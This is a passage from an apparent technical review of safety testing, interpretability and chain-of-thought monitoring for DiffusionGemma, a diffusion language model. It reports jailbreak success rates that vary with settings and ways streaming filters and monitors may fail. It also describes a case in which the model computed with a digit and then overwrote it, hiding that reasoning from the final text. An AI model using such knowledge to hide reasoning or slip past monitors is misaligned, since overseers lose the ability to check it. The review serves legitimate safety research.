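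It is hard to tell from what Google has published whether Gemma 4's safety training survived the conversion to DiffusionGemma. The main text of *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives no safety results. It says the reinforcement learning stage used data adapted from Gemma 4's training, so the model may have received further refusal training.

According to the model card, Google tested five categories of content: child sexual abuse and exploitation, dangerous content such as promotion of suicide, sexually explicit material, hate speech, and harassment. Google used both automated tests and human evaluators, and switched off safety filters to measure the model itself. Google reports "minimal policy violations", large improvements over Gemma 3, and few unjustified refusals.

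The card gives no figures for any of this and no separate comparison with Gemma 4. It describes results "across all model sizes", but DiffusionGemma comes in only one size, so Google probably reused some text from the Gemma 4 card. Google also says in the card that DiffusionGemma undergoes the same safety evaluations as the Gemini models, but reports no results on dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

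Indirect evidence is mixed. DiffusionGemma scored 97.4% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 98.7% for Gemma 4, so some trained behaviour survives conversion almost intact. Performance on agent tasks suffered more, with an average loss of 12 points. The card also reports a drop from 44.1% to 32.0% on a test of finding information in very long texts. A model that retrieves early text less well might also follow safety instructions less reliably late in a long conversation.

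Further training on harmless examples can unintentionally weaken refusals. As a baseline for A2D, Jeung and colleagues trained LLaDA and Dream only on safe replies. The share of plain harmful requests that received harmful answers then rose from 15% to 44% for LLaDA and from almost zero to 32% for Dream. Conversion involves much more training than that baseline did, although Google's data was probably more varied.

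A simple, direct test would be to give the same harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 4, to DiffusionGemma writing autoregressively, and to DiffusionGemma writing by diffusion. As with the capability benchmarks, this would separate the effect of the conversion training from that of writing by diffusion.

### Tests of finished answers and completed tasks

Evaluations that score only a finished answer work for diffusion models without new theory. Nobody needs to know the order in which a model wrote its output to test whether a program works or judge whether a reply contains harmful instructions. The same applies to most dangerous-capability evaluations, in which a model tries to answer expert questions or complete a task such as breaking into a test computer. The software that tests an agent can wait for a finished canvas before running a command. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found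 DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 similarly monitorable on the same tests.

Evaluators can't reuse the parent model's results, even as an upper limit. DiffusionGemma scored below Gemma 4 on nearly every benchmark, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it scored 11.0% without tools, compared with 8.7% for Gemma 4, according to the model card. A dangerous capability could improve in the same way. Users who have the weights can also choose how the model generates text. Dangerous-capability evaluations should therefore use the strongest mode, and refusal tests should cover every mode that users can reach.

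A model's speed affects what a test result means in practice. DiffusionGemma can write nine answers in the time Gemma 4 takes to write one. If each attempt at a dangerous task had a 5% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in nine would be 37%. A report should therefore give the success rate both per attempt and within a fixed time or budget.

### Likelihoods, fixed openings and midpoints

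Some tests use the probability that a model assigns to text it didn't write. For multiple-choice questions, the software can compute log p for each answer and treat the highest as the model's choice. Yuan and colleagues note that exact likelihoods are a known difficulty for discrete diffusion. Bounds are a poor substitute because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true log probabilities of two answers are −10 and −11, but their lower bounds are −12 and −11.5. A test that uses the bounds would record the second answer, even though the model assigns the first a higher probability.

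Single-token answers avoid this problem in a masked model, because one pass gives the probabilities for a single blank. Longer answers need the slower exact scoring, which takes one pass per token. DiffusionGemma can provide exact likelihoods when it runs autoregressively, but these don't describe its diffusion mode.

Other tests supply the opening of a reply and let the model continue, for example to check whether it still refuses after a harmful opening. With a diffusion model, the evaluator also has to choose where to place the supplied text, at which step to insert it, and whether the sampler may overwrite it. DiffusionGemma's sampler can replace text on the canvas with noise at the next step, but text in the cache is permanent, so supplying the same words in each place would test different things. A refusal test that supplies text only at the opening would miss much of the weakness that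 A2D is designed to fix.

Resampling tests stop a reply partway and generate many continuations to measure how much the outcome depends on what came before. An autoregressive model can be stopped after any token, but a 2,560-token answer from DiffusionGemma has only nine equivalent stopping points, the boundaries between its ten canvases. To resume from inside a canvas, the software must save the unfinished tokens, the previous predictions and the step number. Cutting a finished canvas in half and adding noise to the second half creates a state that the model may never have reached on its own.

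### Step counts, sampler settings and judges

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on how evaluators run it. Three of the studies tested the same versions of LLaDA and Dream, without added defences, using the same diffusion-specific attack and StrongREJECT questions.

| Study | LLaDA, harmful replies | Dream, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Jeung and colleagues | 82.1% | 77.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | 89.0% | 42.5% |
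| Wang and colleagues | 8.6% | 3.8% |

The figures for Dream differ by a factor of 20, far more than chance could explain. Jeung and colleagues generally used 512-token replies, while Lee and colleagues used 128. Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts of two judge models, and Wang and colleagues used a single, older one. The papers may also have used different versions of the attack. Nobody can work out from the published numbers how much each difference contributed, so a claim that a defence brings harmful replies below 5% means little without the undefended model's score under the same conditions.

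The next table gives examples of how much individual settings can matter.

| Setting to report | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Writing mode | DiffusionGemma scored 69% on AIME by diffusion and 84% autoregressively |
| Maximum number of steps | Before reinforcement learning, DiffusionGemma wrote well with up to 192 steps per canvas and fell into loops with 48 |
| Writing order | One attack on LLaDA with A2D succeeded 22.5% of the time from left to right and 8.8% from right to left |
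| Reply length | Attacks on the original LLaDA 1.5 succeeded less often when replies were shorter |
| Judge | For one attack on MOSA, two judges gave success rates of 14.7% and 8.3% |

A fair report should also state the block size, the temperature, the rules for accepting tokens and stopping, the average number of steps, and the number of repeated runs. NVIDIA's listing for DiffusionGemma comes close, giving the sampler's name, the 48-step limit, the temperature schedule, both entropy thresholds, the serving software and the processor. Refusal tests can reasonably start with the recommended settings, but they should include others too, because people who download the weights can change them.

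Evaluators also need to measure a model's capability under the same settings as its safety. When Jeung and colleagues made Dream write from right to left, the success rate of one attack fell from 19% to below 1% because the model mostly produced end markers, not because it had become safer. It probably did this because its developers built it from Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model trained to write from left to right. A test that counted only harmful replies would have rated this configuration the safest, even though it was broken.

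### Filters that read streaming text

Filters that check the user's request work the same way for diffusion models, because the request is complete when it arrives. Many services also filter the reply while the model is still writing it, so that they can stop it before the user has read much. With an autoregressive model, every token the filter sees is final, but on DiffusionGemma's canvas any token may change until the last step, and early canvases are mostly random words. A filter trained on ordinary text would probably raise many false alarms on those early canvases, and could miss harmful content that takes shape only in the final steps.

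The simplest solution is to check each canvas when it is finished and release it only if it passes. DiffusionGemma finishes a canvas in a fraction of a second, so the wait is short. A classifier can read the whole canvas in one pass, so it can use the end of a passage to assess the beginning. This could work better than a filter that sees only half a sentence. The service would have to hide unfinished canvases from users, including any animation of the denoising. Agents should not run a command until the classifier has approved the whole canvas.

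Filters can also use signals from inside the denoising process. A2D training makes the end marker more likely as soon as harmful text starts to form, so the marker's probability can serve as a warning. With LLaDA 1.5, Jeung and colleagues stopped replies when this probability exceeded 0.9 at the first blank in the first step. This made refusals 6 times faster, and the system wrongly refused 1.6% of the harmless XSTest questions. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19 times faster, with somewhat more wrong refusals. But the signal comes from the same training as the refusals, so a request that gets past the model's refusal training may well get past this check too. A service would still need a separate filter for the finished text.

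## Checking tools that read a model's internals

Behavioural tests and filters cover only what a model writes. Interpretability researchers also study the activity inside the network, partly to catch a model that behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons. Their main tools still run on diffusion models because these are also transformers, but researchers have to refit most of the tools for text that is partly blank or noisy. It is also much harder to trace why a diffusion model wrote a particular word.

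### Five tools and their assumptions

At every position in the text, a transformer carries a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this stream and adds its result back.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in the stream, such as whether a statement is false. With x for the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, a linear probe computes

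p = σ(w · x)

where w is a list of learned weights and σ turns the result into a probability. The method assumes that the network represents the property in a simple, linear way. A more complex probe might find more, but *Grounding Probes* (2026) warns that it can also compute the answer itself, which would reveal little about the network.

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds x from a large dictionary of learned directions v, using only a few at a time:

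x ≈ b + Σ fⱼ vⱼ

Here b is a constant and fⱼ is the strength of feature j, which is usually zero. The autoencoder is reliable only on activity that resembles its training data.

Steering adds a direction v to the residual stream x while the model generates text, so that x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction can come from an autoencoder, a probe, or the average difference in activations between two sets of texts. Steering relies on the assumption that adding the same direction has much the same effect wherever it is added.

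The logit lens applies a network's final output step to an earlier layer to show which tokens score highest there. It works only if earlier layers use roughly the same format as the last one. The researcher also has to know which token each position is predicting. In LLaDA it is the token at that position, while in Dream it is the next token, as in autoregressive models.

Researchers use circuit tracing to find the components that produce a behaviour. A common technique is patching, which means copying a component's activity from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), probing shows whether the network encodes a property, patching shows whether a component causes a behaviour, and circuit analysis aims to recover the whole algorithm.

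None of these tools strictly needs left-to-right attention. But while an autoregressive model computes each position once, DiffusionGemma computes it about 12 times. A 256-token canvas therefore has about 3,000 residual stream vectors per layer instead of 256, and a tool that works at one denoising step may fail at another.

### Circuits and noise levels in small models

The clearest evidence that circuit tools carry over to diffusion models comes from *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026). Catruna and Radoi trained small autoregressive and masked diffusion models of the same design, with one to three attention layers, and studied induction, the ability to complete a repeated passage by copying from its other occurrence.

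Both kinds of model needed at least two layers. In the diffusion models, one attention head in the first layer collects information from a blank's left neighbour and another from its right neighbour. Heads in the second layer then find the place with matching neighbours and copy the missing token. Two-layer models did this equally well whether the other copy came earlier or later in the text. Removing either neighbour head roughly halved the effect.

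The circuit resembles the autoregressive one, but an autoregressive model can search for a match using the token it has just read. A diffusion model must first identify a blank by its surroundings, because all masks look the same.

Catruna and Radoi also found that the models represent internally how much of the text is masked, although nothing in the input states it. After the first attention layer, a linear probe on a single position explained 82–91% of the variation in the masking rate. When they patched this signal from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one, the model's uncertainty rose by an average of about 40% of the difference between the two texts.

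A probe for another property could pick up this signal by accident. If a researcher collected true statements mostly from late steps and false ones mostly from early steps, the probe might learn to detect noise instead of falsehood. Training and testing on true and false statements with matched noise levels would avoid this. The result may not extend to DiffusionGemma, which has no masks to count, and the models tested were far smaller than any in use.

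Researchers who build hallucination detectors for diffusion models already have to choose which denoising steps to use. *HIVE* (2026) uses the model's activity in the last few steps, at the final token and at positions whose token has just changed. *TRE* (2026), which uses the entropy of newly revealed tokens, found that correct and hallucinated answers differ most near the end of denoising. *DeMTS* (2026) treats the whole run as a time series, because an error can emerge partway through.

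### Sparse autoencoders in DLM-Scope

In *DLM-Scope* (February 2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues introduced the first set of sparse autoencoders for diffusion language models. They studied Dream 7B and LLaDA 8B, with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B as autoregressive comparisons. For each model they trained 36 autoencoders, covering six layers and six levels of sparsity. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features and was trained on 150 million tokens.

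The software masked each text at a random rate, as in the models' own training, to cover all noise levels, and then ran the model on it once. One version of the autoencoder learned only from masked positions and the other only from visible ones. This split matters because the model has to predict masked tokens, while visible ones only provide context.

Reconstruction improved steadily as the autoencoders used more features, and the deepest layers needed the most features. Wang and colleagues also replaced the residual stream with its reconstruction and measured the effect on the model's predictions. In an autoregressive model, this usually makes the predictions worse, but in the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, very sparse autoencoders made them slightly better. A perfect reconstruction would leave the predictions unchanged, so this improvement does not prove that the reconstruction was accurate.

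As a test of whether people could understand the features, one language model described each feature from examples and then predicted which new texts would activate it. Published examples range from a detector for the letters "ht", with 100% accuracy, to one for the letter "e", with 29%.

The steering experiments added a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps. The score combines how much more of the concept appeared in the text with 0.3 times the relative improvement in fluency, measured by perplexity.

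| Layer | Qwen2.5 | Dream, trained on masked positions | Dream, trained on visible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream scored higher than Qwen at five of the six layers. Wang and colleagues put diffusion's typical advantage in deep layers at 2 to 10 times, which overstates the Dream results. At layer 23 the advantage is at most 1.6 times, and at layer 27 a ratio is meaningless because Qwen's score is negative. The comparison also favours Dream, because the software pushed each position in Dream up to 30 times but each position in Qwen only once.

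The researchers then used the features to compare different orders of revealing tokens on 800 grade-school math problems. Dream solved 8% when it revealed tokens in random order and 56–59% when it revealed the most certain ones first. In the more successful orders, features in the deep layers kept changing after the model had fixed the token. A single reading taken when a token first appears would miss these changes.

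An autoencoder trained on the base version of Dream worked almost equally well on the version trained to follow instructions, except at layer 27. Wang and colleagues did not test whether an autoencoder trained on Qwen works on Dream, which is the transfer that matters most for reusing existing tools. They also did not look for features linked to deception or other safety problems, or study models that use random tokens as noise. Their reconstruction scores are averages over all masking rates, so an autoencoder could do badly at one rate and still score well.

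### Steering at the right step

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) report in *Steering Without Breaking* that constant steering wastes effort and damages the text. They trained autoencoders on four masked diffusion models and tracked features for topic, sentiment and style. In MDLM, a 124-million-parameter model, topic features reached half of their final growth after 2% of the steps and sentiment features after 23%. In Dream, all three attributes emerged in the last quarter of the steps. The researchers attribute this to Dream's autoregressive origin.

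They therefore steered hardest at the steps where an attribute was forming. On MDLM, this produced the target attribute about as reliably as constant steering, but it raised perplexity from 46 to 60 rather than to 86. *TRACESTEER* (2026) computes a new direction at every step from the model's previous draft and current activity.

Whether autoencoders are worth using depends on the model. The table compares constant and adaptive autoencoder steering with steering by the difference between two sets of texts. Scores are averaged over the three attributes. Success is a classifier's confidence that the text has the target attribute, and fluency is a language model's rating from 1 to 5.

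| | LLaDA, success | LLaDA, fluency | Dream, success | Dream, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35% | 3.56 | 31% | 3.75 |
| Autoencoder, constant | 95% | 2.56 | 99.5% | 2.05 |
| Autoencoder, adaptive | 85% | 2.97 | 99% | 2.21 |
| Simple difference | 53% | 3.41 | 95.5% | 2.96 |

The simple method barely worked on LLaDA. On Dream it was arguably the best choice, because it scored only a few points lower on success and produced much more fluent text. Safety researchers who want to steer a diffusion model should therefore try the simple method before training autoencoders.

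### How DiffusionGemma assembles an answer

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Google DeepMind researchers examined what happens between denoising steps, mostly by displaying the model's top predictions at each step. They found several behaviours that an autoregressive model can't produce in its text.

DiffusionGemma estimates the length of its answer before it has chosen the words. They asked it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, it gave nearly 100% probability to padding, the filler after the end of an answer, at every position beyond about 55. The final answer had 50 tokens. If pᵢ is the probability of padding at position i, the expected length is

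E = Σ (1 − pᵢ)

This estimate followed the true length closely as the researchers asked for more or fewer sentences, and it was almost exact by the second step after that.

The model can also correct an early answer, as it did in Google's arithmetic test. The researchers asked it to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, giving the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 the top prediction was 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in the square roots of the two limits further along the canvas and changed the answer to 8. (The count is 9 only if it includes 400 itself.) But the model sometimes settled on a wrong answer before the reasoning was ready.

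DiffusionGemma sometimes settles on a word before settling on its position. When it wrote a function to check balanced brackets, it gave the word "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions in the function's description before placing it. The researchers call this token smearing. It did not occur when the model wrote a Collatz sequence, where each number depends on the one before and so could not be predicted in advance.

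In sequence smearing, the model holds two versions of a passage at once. Before it arrived at 9 in the square-number problem, it gave about equal probability to a one-digit answer and a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit would have moved all the following words by one place, so the canvas contained two overlapping copies of the sentence that differed mainly in spacing. The researchers suspected that the model might also hold two passages with different meanings, but found no convincing example.

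The last case matters most for oversight. The researchers gave DiffusionGemma a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" wherever the last digit was 3. In the ordinary Fibonacci series, for instance, 13 would become "1Gold", but calculating the next term, 21, would still require the 13. DiffusionGemma sometimes solved the task by writing the 3, using it to calculate later terms, and then replacing it with "Gold", so the finished text did not show the digit it had used.

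### Why causes are harder to trace

In left-to-right text, a researcher looking for the tokens that influenced the fortieth token has 39 candidates, all visible in the final answer. On a diffusion canvas, the influence may come from a token further along in the text, or from one that has since disappeared, as the 3 did.

The number of possible links also grows. Among 256 tokens written in order, there are 32,640 pairs in which an earlier token could influence a later one. If a 256-token canvas takes 12 steps and every position can influence every position in the next step, there are about 720,000 links, 22 times as many. Most will be unimportant, but a researcher doesn't know in advance which ones to ignore.

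Recording when each token settles helps only partly. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) found that DiffusionGemma typically accepts 13 to 26 content tokens at a time, so the record can't show which of them depended on which. For structured data, the order of acceptance was almost unrelated to the order on the page.

Patching should eventually give better answers. In the number sequence, a researcher could change the 3 to a 4 at one step and check whether the later terms change. The software would also have to change the self-conditioning input, which carries the 3 forward too. Even then, the model might recalculate the correct digit from the rest of the canvas. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* lists patching across denoising steps as an open problem, so the evidence for the role of the 3 is still the order in which the predictions appeared. It is also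 unknown how often any of these behaviours occur.

The researchers also struggled to get the logit lens to work on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers, and could not explain why. They suggest trying the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. Patching is also difficult, as it would be in the parent model, Gemma 4, because both are mixture-of-experts networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that patching one layer of such a network can change which experts later layers select, which makes the patch's effect harder to isolate.

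Two things limit the damage. The software can save every intermediate canvas, which gives researchers a record of drafts and revisions that an autoregressive model's text doesn't contain. DiffusionGemma also writes its canvases in order, so the causes of anything in the third canvas lie in the prompt, the first two canvases or the third itself. This ordering would help less if the canvases were larger.

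### What survives conversion

If a diffusion model converted from an autoregressive one keeps its parent's features, safety researchers could reuse tools built for the parent. The conversion seems to preserve the network's overall organisation. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream. In LLaDA, which has no autoregressive parent, the first 13 or so layers change it very little. Dream doesn't show this pattern, and its changes from layer to layer closely match those of its parent, Qwen2.5. This is only indirect evidence about features, because two networks can change the residual stream by similar amounts at each layer while representing different things.

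*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) directly compares the circuits of two parent models with those of their converted models. For each model, it identifies the 1,000 most influential connections between components on each of four tasks, using only problems that both models in a pair solved. The table shows roughly how many of the 1,000 each pair shared, calculated from the overlaps the paper reports.

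| Task | Qwen2.5 and Dream | Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person in a short story | 320 | 160 |
| Choosing a later year than the one given | 450 | 100 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 370 | 35 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 16 | 60 |

The story task relied on the shared connections. When Kong and colleagues disabled them, accuracy fell to 28%, compared with 92% when they disabled the same number of other connections. In the number task, almost nothing carried over. The centre of the circuit also moved from about layer 17 to layer 5 in both pairs, and it moved forward by a similar amount when the model filled in a phrase.

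A tool aimed at one component of the parent model could therefore keep working on tasks where the answer follows from earlier text, but fail without warning on tasks that involve planning ahead. Kong and colleagues also found that the converted models spread computation over more components, so watching a single attention head would reveal less. Conversion changed both the training data and the method, so they can't separate the two effects.

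Nobody has yet published the equivalent test for Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma. One suitable method is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) explains that a crosscoder separates the features the models share from those only one has. Researchers would have to run it at several noise levels, since a feature might be preserved on clean text but not on a half-finished canvas.

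A probe built for Gemma 4 is most likely to work on DiffusionGemma's causal pass over the prompt and each finished canvas, because the text there is clean and the model computes each position once. The probe would show how the model represents the finished text, but could miss reasoning that took place only during denoising. *Grounding Probes* instead applies a probe to a separate model that reads the answer. This works whatever kind of model wrote the answer, but could miss the same reasoning.

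### Earlier tests on recurrent networks

Interpretability researchers faced a similar question in 2024, when Mamba and RWKV looked like possible successors to the transformer. Both are recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the text. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tried to reproduce three transformer results in them: steering with average differences in activations, the tuned lens, and probes that recover a correct answer from a model trained to give a wrong one.

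Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with transformers and found that most features were similar. Mamba's induction circuit also had much the same structure as a transformer's, except that it stored information about each token one position late. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, found no systematic difference in features, though in two very small models.

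This history is encouraging about features, which seem to depend more on language than on the network that processes it, but it is much less informative about causes. Mamba changed the network but still generated text from left to right and computed each position once, so researchers could still assume that causes come earlier in the text. They can't rely on that assumption with diffusion models, even though these models still use the transformer.

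## Checking the monitoring of written reasoning

To learn why a model did something, developers often start by reading its chain of thought, because tracing causes inside the network is slow. A second model, called a monitor, can read all of it and flag signs of cheating or sabotage. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. DiffusionGemma also writes out its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, but it does more of its computation between readable states than an autoregressive model does, so the text might reveal less.

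### Why long reasoning passes through text

The case for monitoring rests partly on how transformers work. During a forward pass, information moves up from layer to layer and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer again only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a problem needs a thousand calculations, each depending on the one before, the model has to write down some intermediate results. A monitor can then read part of the reasoning that the answer depended on.

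In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) used this argument to recommend that developers invest in monitoring and consider how their design decisions affect it. They also warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The argument covers only long reasoning. A model can make a harmful decision within a single forward pass if the decision takes only a few steps. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that the written steps are in plain language. Models write readable reasoning mainly because they were first trained on human text, and later training can make their reasoning less readable.

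### Counting opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified the argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can run without passing through a readable state, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

To count depth, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because the circuit can add two pairs in parallel and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

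Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies a simple function to the result (1), for a depth of 2.
- The second hidden layer multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3.

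The total is 9. For real networks, nobody can feasibly find the shallowest possible circuit, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an autoregressive model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand

depth = 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this gives 11,662, and doubling the length would add only 20. Their automatic calculator takes seconds instead of hours but gives 14,856, because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit.

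An autoregressive model writes a readable token after every pass, so its opaque depth is that of one pass, however long the answer. If a model instead fed its internal state back into itself a thousand times before writing anything, its opaque depth would be about a thousand times greater. A diffusion model's opaque depth depends on whether people can read the information carried from one denoising step to the next.

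### The two figures for DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma passes on its canvas tokens and the self-conditioning numbers, which are averages of the candidate tokens' embeddings at each position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives the depth both ways for a text of 256,000 tokens. The 12-step row in the table is an estimate from the published figures.

| | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
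|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, state between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, state unreadable, 12 steps | about 160,000 | 7.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, state unreadable, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The estimate assumes that every step adds the same depth. Going from 1 step to 48 adds 584,445 to the depth, or 12,435 per step. Since DiffusionGemma typically stops after about 12 steps, the often-quoted factor of 28.6 is for its worst case.

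All these figures come from the automatic calculator and are safest for comparing a model with its own parent. The calculator gives the larger Gemma 4 31B a depth of only 13,750, well below that of the 26B model. This is surprising because Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models like the 26B probably have less depth than dense ones.

Although DiffusionGemma's state is unreadable, it does less step-by-step computation in total than Gemma 4. Gemma 4 needs 256 passes to write 256 tokens, with a combined depth of up to 5.4 million. DiffusionGemma writes the same number with a depth of about 160,000, or 34 times less. It can run a longer chain of computation than Gemma 4 without a readable intermediate step, but it can't fit the equivalent of a long written argument into a single canvas.

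### Is the state between steps readable?

Anyone can print the canvas tokens, so the Google DeepMind researchers tested what else the self-conditioning numbers contain by removing most of the information in them. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and set all the others to one constant value, which erased the differences among those other tokens.

Keeping only the top 8 tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, didn't change the scores on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. Stricter limits tended to lower them. DiffusionGemma therefore doesn't need a hidden message spread over thousands of unlikely tokens to do well on these benchmarks. The scores are averages, though, and the researchers leave it to future work to find individual problems on which the restriction fails.

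The restricted state can still carry much more information than a single token. An autoregressive model sends at most 18 bits from its last layer back to its first in one pass, because it chooses one token from a vocabulary of 262,000. A canvas of 256 tokens can convey about 4,600 bits, and a ranked list of eight candidates at every position can convey nearly 37,000. Whether a monitor can follow the reasoning depends on what those candidates are.

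The researchers therefore generated answers to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared the candidates at every step with the finished text. They counted a candidate as identified in any of these cases:

- It matched the final token at its own position.
- It matched a final token up to ten positions away.
- It was among the 50 tokens most similar to one of those final tokens.

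Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the candidates above 3% probability met one of these conditions. The top-8 rule left many more candidates unidentified, especially late in denoising, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are mostly arbitrary. The researchers couldn't rule out that the unidentified candidates carry reasoning, so the 3% rule gives better evidence.

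The matching rule is loose: it accepts up to 51 tokens at each of 21 positions, so as many as 1,071 different tokens can count as a match. Commas and common words will often match by chance. Comparing the same candidates with an unrelated answer would show how often this happens and make the 85% easier to interpret.

The unidentified candidates may also matter out of proportion to their number. DiffusionGemma used the digit 3 in a calculation and then replaced it with "Gold", which shows that a useful intermediate result need not resemble the final text. Cases like this are the most important ones to examine when monitoring for concealed reasoning.

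### Monitoring DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

The researchers also tested monitoring directly, using evaluations that OpenAI had released. These come in three kinds:

- **Intervention:** the evaluator changes the prompt in a way that changes the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to detect the effect in the reasoning.
- **Process:** every correct solution has to use one of a few known routes, such as a named theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence of one.
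- **Outcome property:** the evaluator knows something about the result in advance. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the tests pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor looks for signs of this.

The score is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

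DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored similarly, but the evaluations did not isolate what happens inside a canvas. DiffusionGemma's answers ran over many canvases, and reasoning from one canvas to the next is autoregressive. The results therefore don't rule out that a model could be much harder to monitor if it did all its important reasoning in fewer than 256 tokens.

DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every evaluation. This probably put it at a disadvantage, because earlier work found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor. The researchers could not correct for the difference because developers cannot set how long either model reasons.

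The most serious gap in the comparison is the data it had to leave out. It excludes five intervention datasets because at least one of the models barely reacted to the change in the prompt, and the only publicly available outcome-property dataset because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. The comparison therefore has no outcome-property case in which a monitor had to catch DiffusionGemma cheating, and catching cheating is the main purpose of monitoring.

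Monitors could also read the drafts. The researchers suggest giving monitors the most likely intermediate tokens, and think this might even make diffusion models more monitorable than autoregressive ones. With 12 steps per canvas, the monitor would have to read 12 times as much text, before counting alternative candidates. Removing duplicates would reduce this, since many positions barely change between steps.

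### Google DeepMind and Redwood Research disagree

The Google DeepMind researchers conclude that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency benefits of an autoregressive chain of thought. They limit this conclusion to the model they tested and warn that larger canvases, a different architecture or a lot of reinforcement learning on final results could make future models much less readable.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the design instead of the trained model. It counts a state as readable only if it meets three conditions. The model must have learned to produce the state by imitating material that people can understand. The state must consist only of tokens that got their meaning from that training. And the developer must not have changed the model to treat those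 tokens as another kind of data.

Ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning, doesn't affect the classification, so a developer can work out the depth before paying for a training run. The table applies the rule to several designs, including COCONUT, a Meta method that feeds the network's internal state back in instead of writing tokens.

| Design | What it passes on | Opaque serial depth |
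|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | one token after each pass | one pass |
| LLaDA and Dream | tokens and masks | one pass |
| DiffusionGemma | tokens and self-conditioning numbers | one pass × denoising steps |
| Looped transformer | internal activity, before each token | one pass × loops |
| COCONUT | internal activity, in place of tokens | one pass × reasoning steps |

DiffusionGemma fails the test because an average of several embeddings is not a token that ever appears in human text. Limiting the average to eight tokens wouldn't help, because the result still isn't a token. Removing self-conditioning would let the model pass, but would reduce quality somewhat if the benchmark results under stricter limits are a guide.

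Google DeepMind's measurements and Redwood's rule conflict less than they appear to, because the measurements show how readable one model's state is now, while the rule is about what a design would allow. DiffusionGemma could have a readable state today, and a successor with the same design could have an unreadable one.

But the rule probably treats DiffusionGemma too much like COCONUT. DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning numbers come from the same predictions that produce its text, and Google's first training stage pushed those predictions towards the correct tokens at every noise level. This ties the state much more closely to human language than COCONUT's internal activity is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging a state partly by what training optimised it to do. By that standard, DiffusionGemma falls somewhere in between.

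The tie could break if training sent error signals from a later step back through the self-conditioning numbers, because these signals would adjust the numbers to suit the next step, whether or not people could still read them. Sheffield and colleagues consider this an especially likely way for a state to become hard to monitor, and explicitly rule it out.

Their low rating for LLaDA is well founded. A plain masked model never changes a token after keeping it, so the final text contains everything the model passed from step to step except the order in which it kept the tokens. Without self-conditioning, DiffusionGemma would also get a low depth under the rule, although a useful intermediate token could still disappear from the answer.

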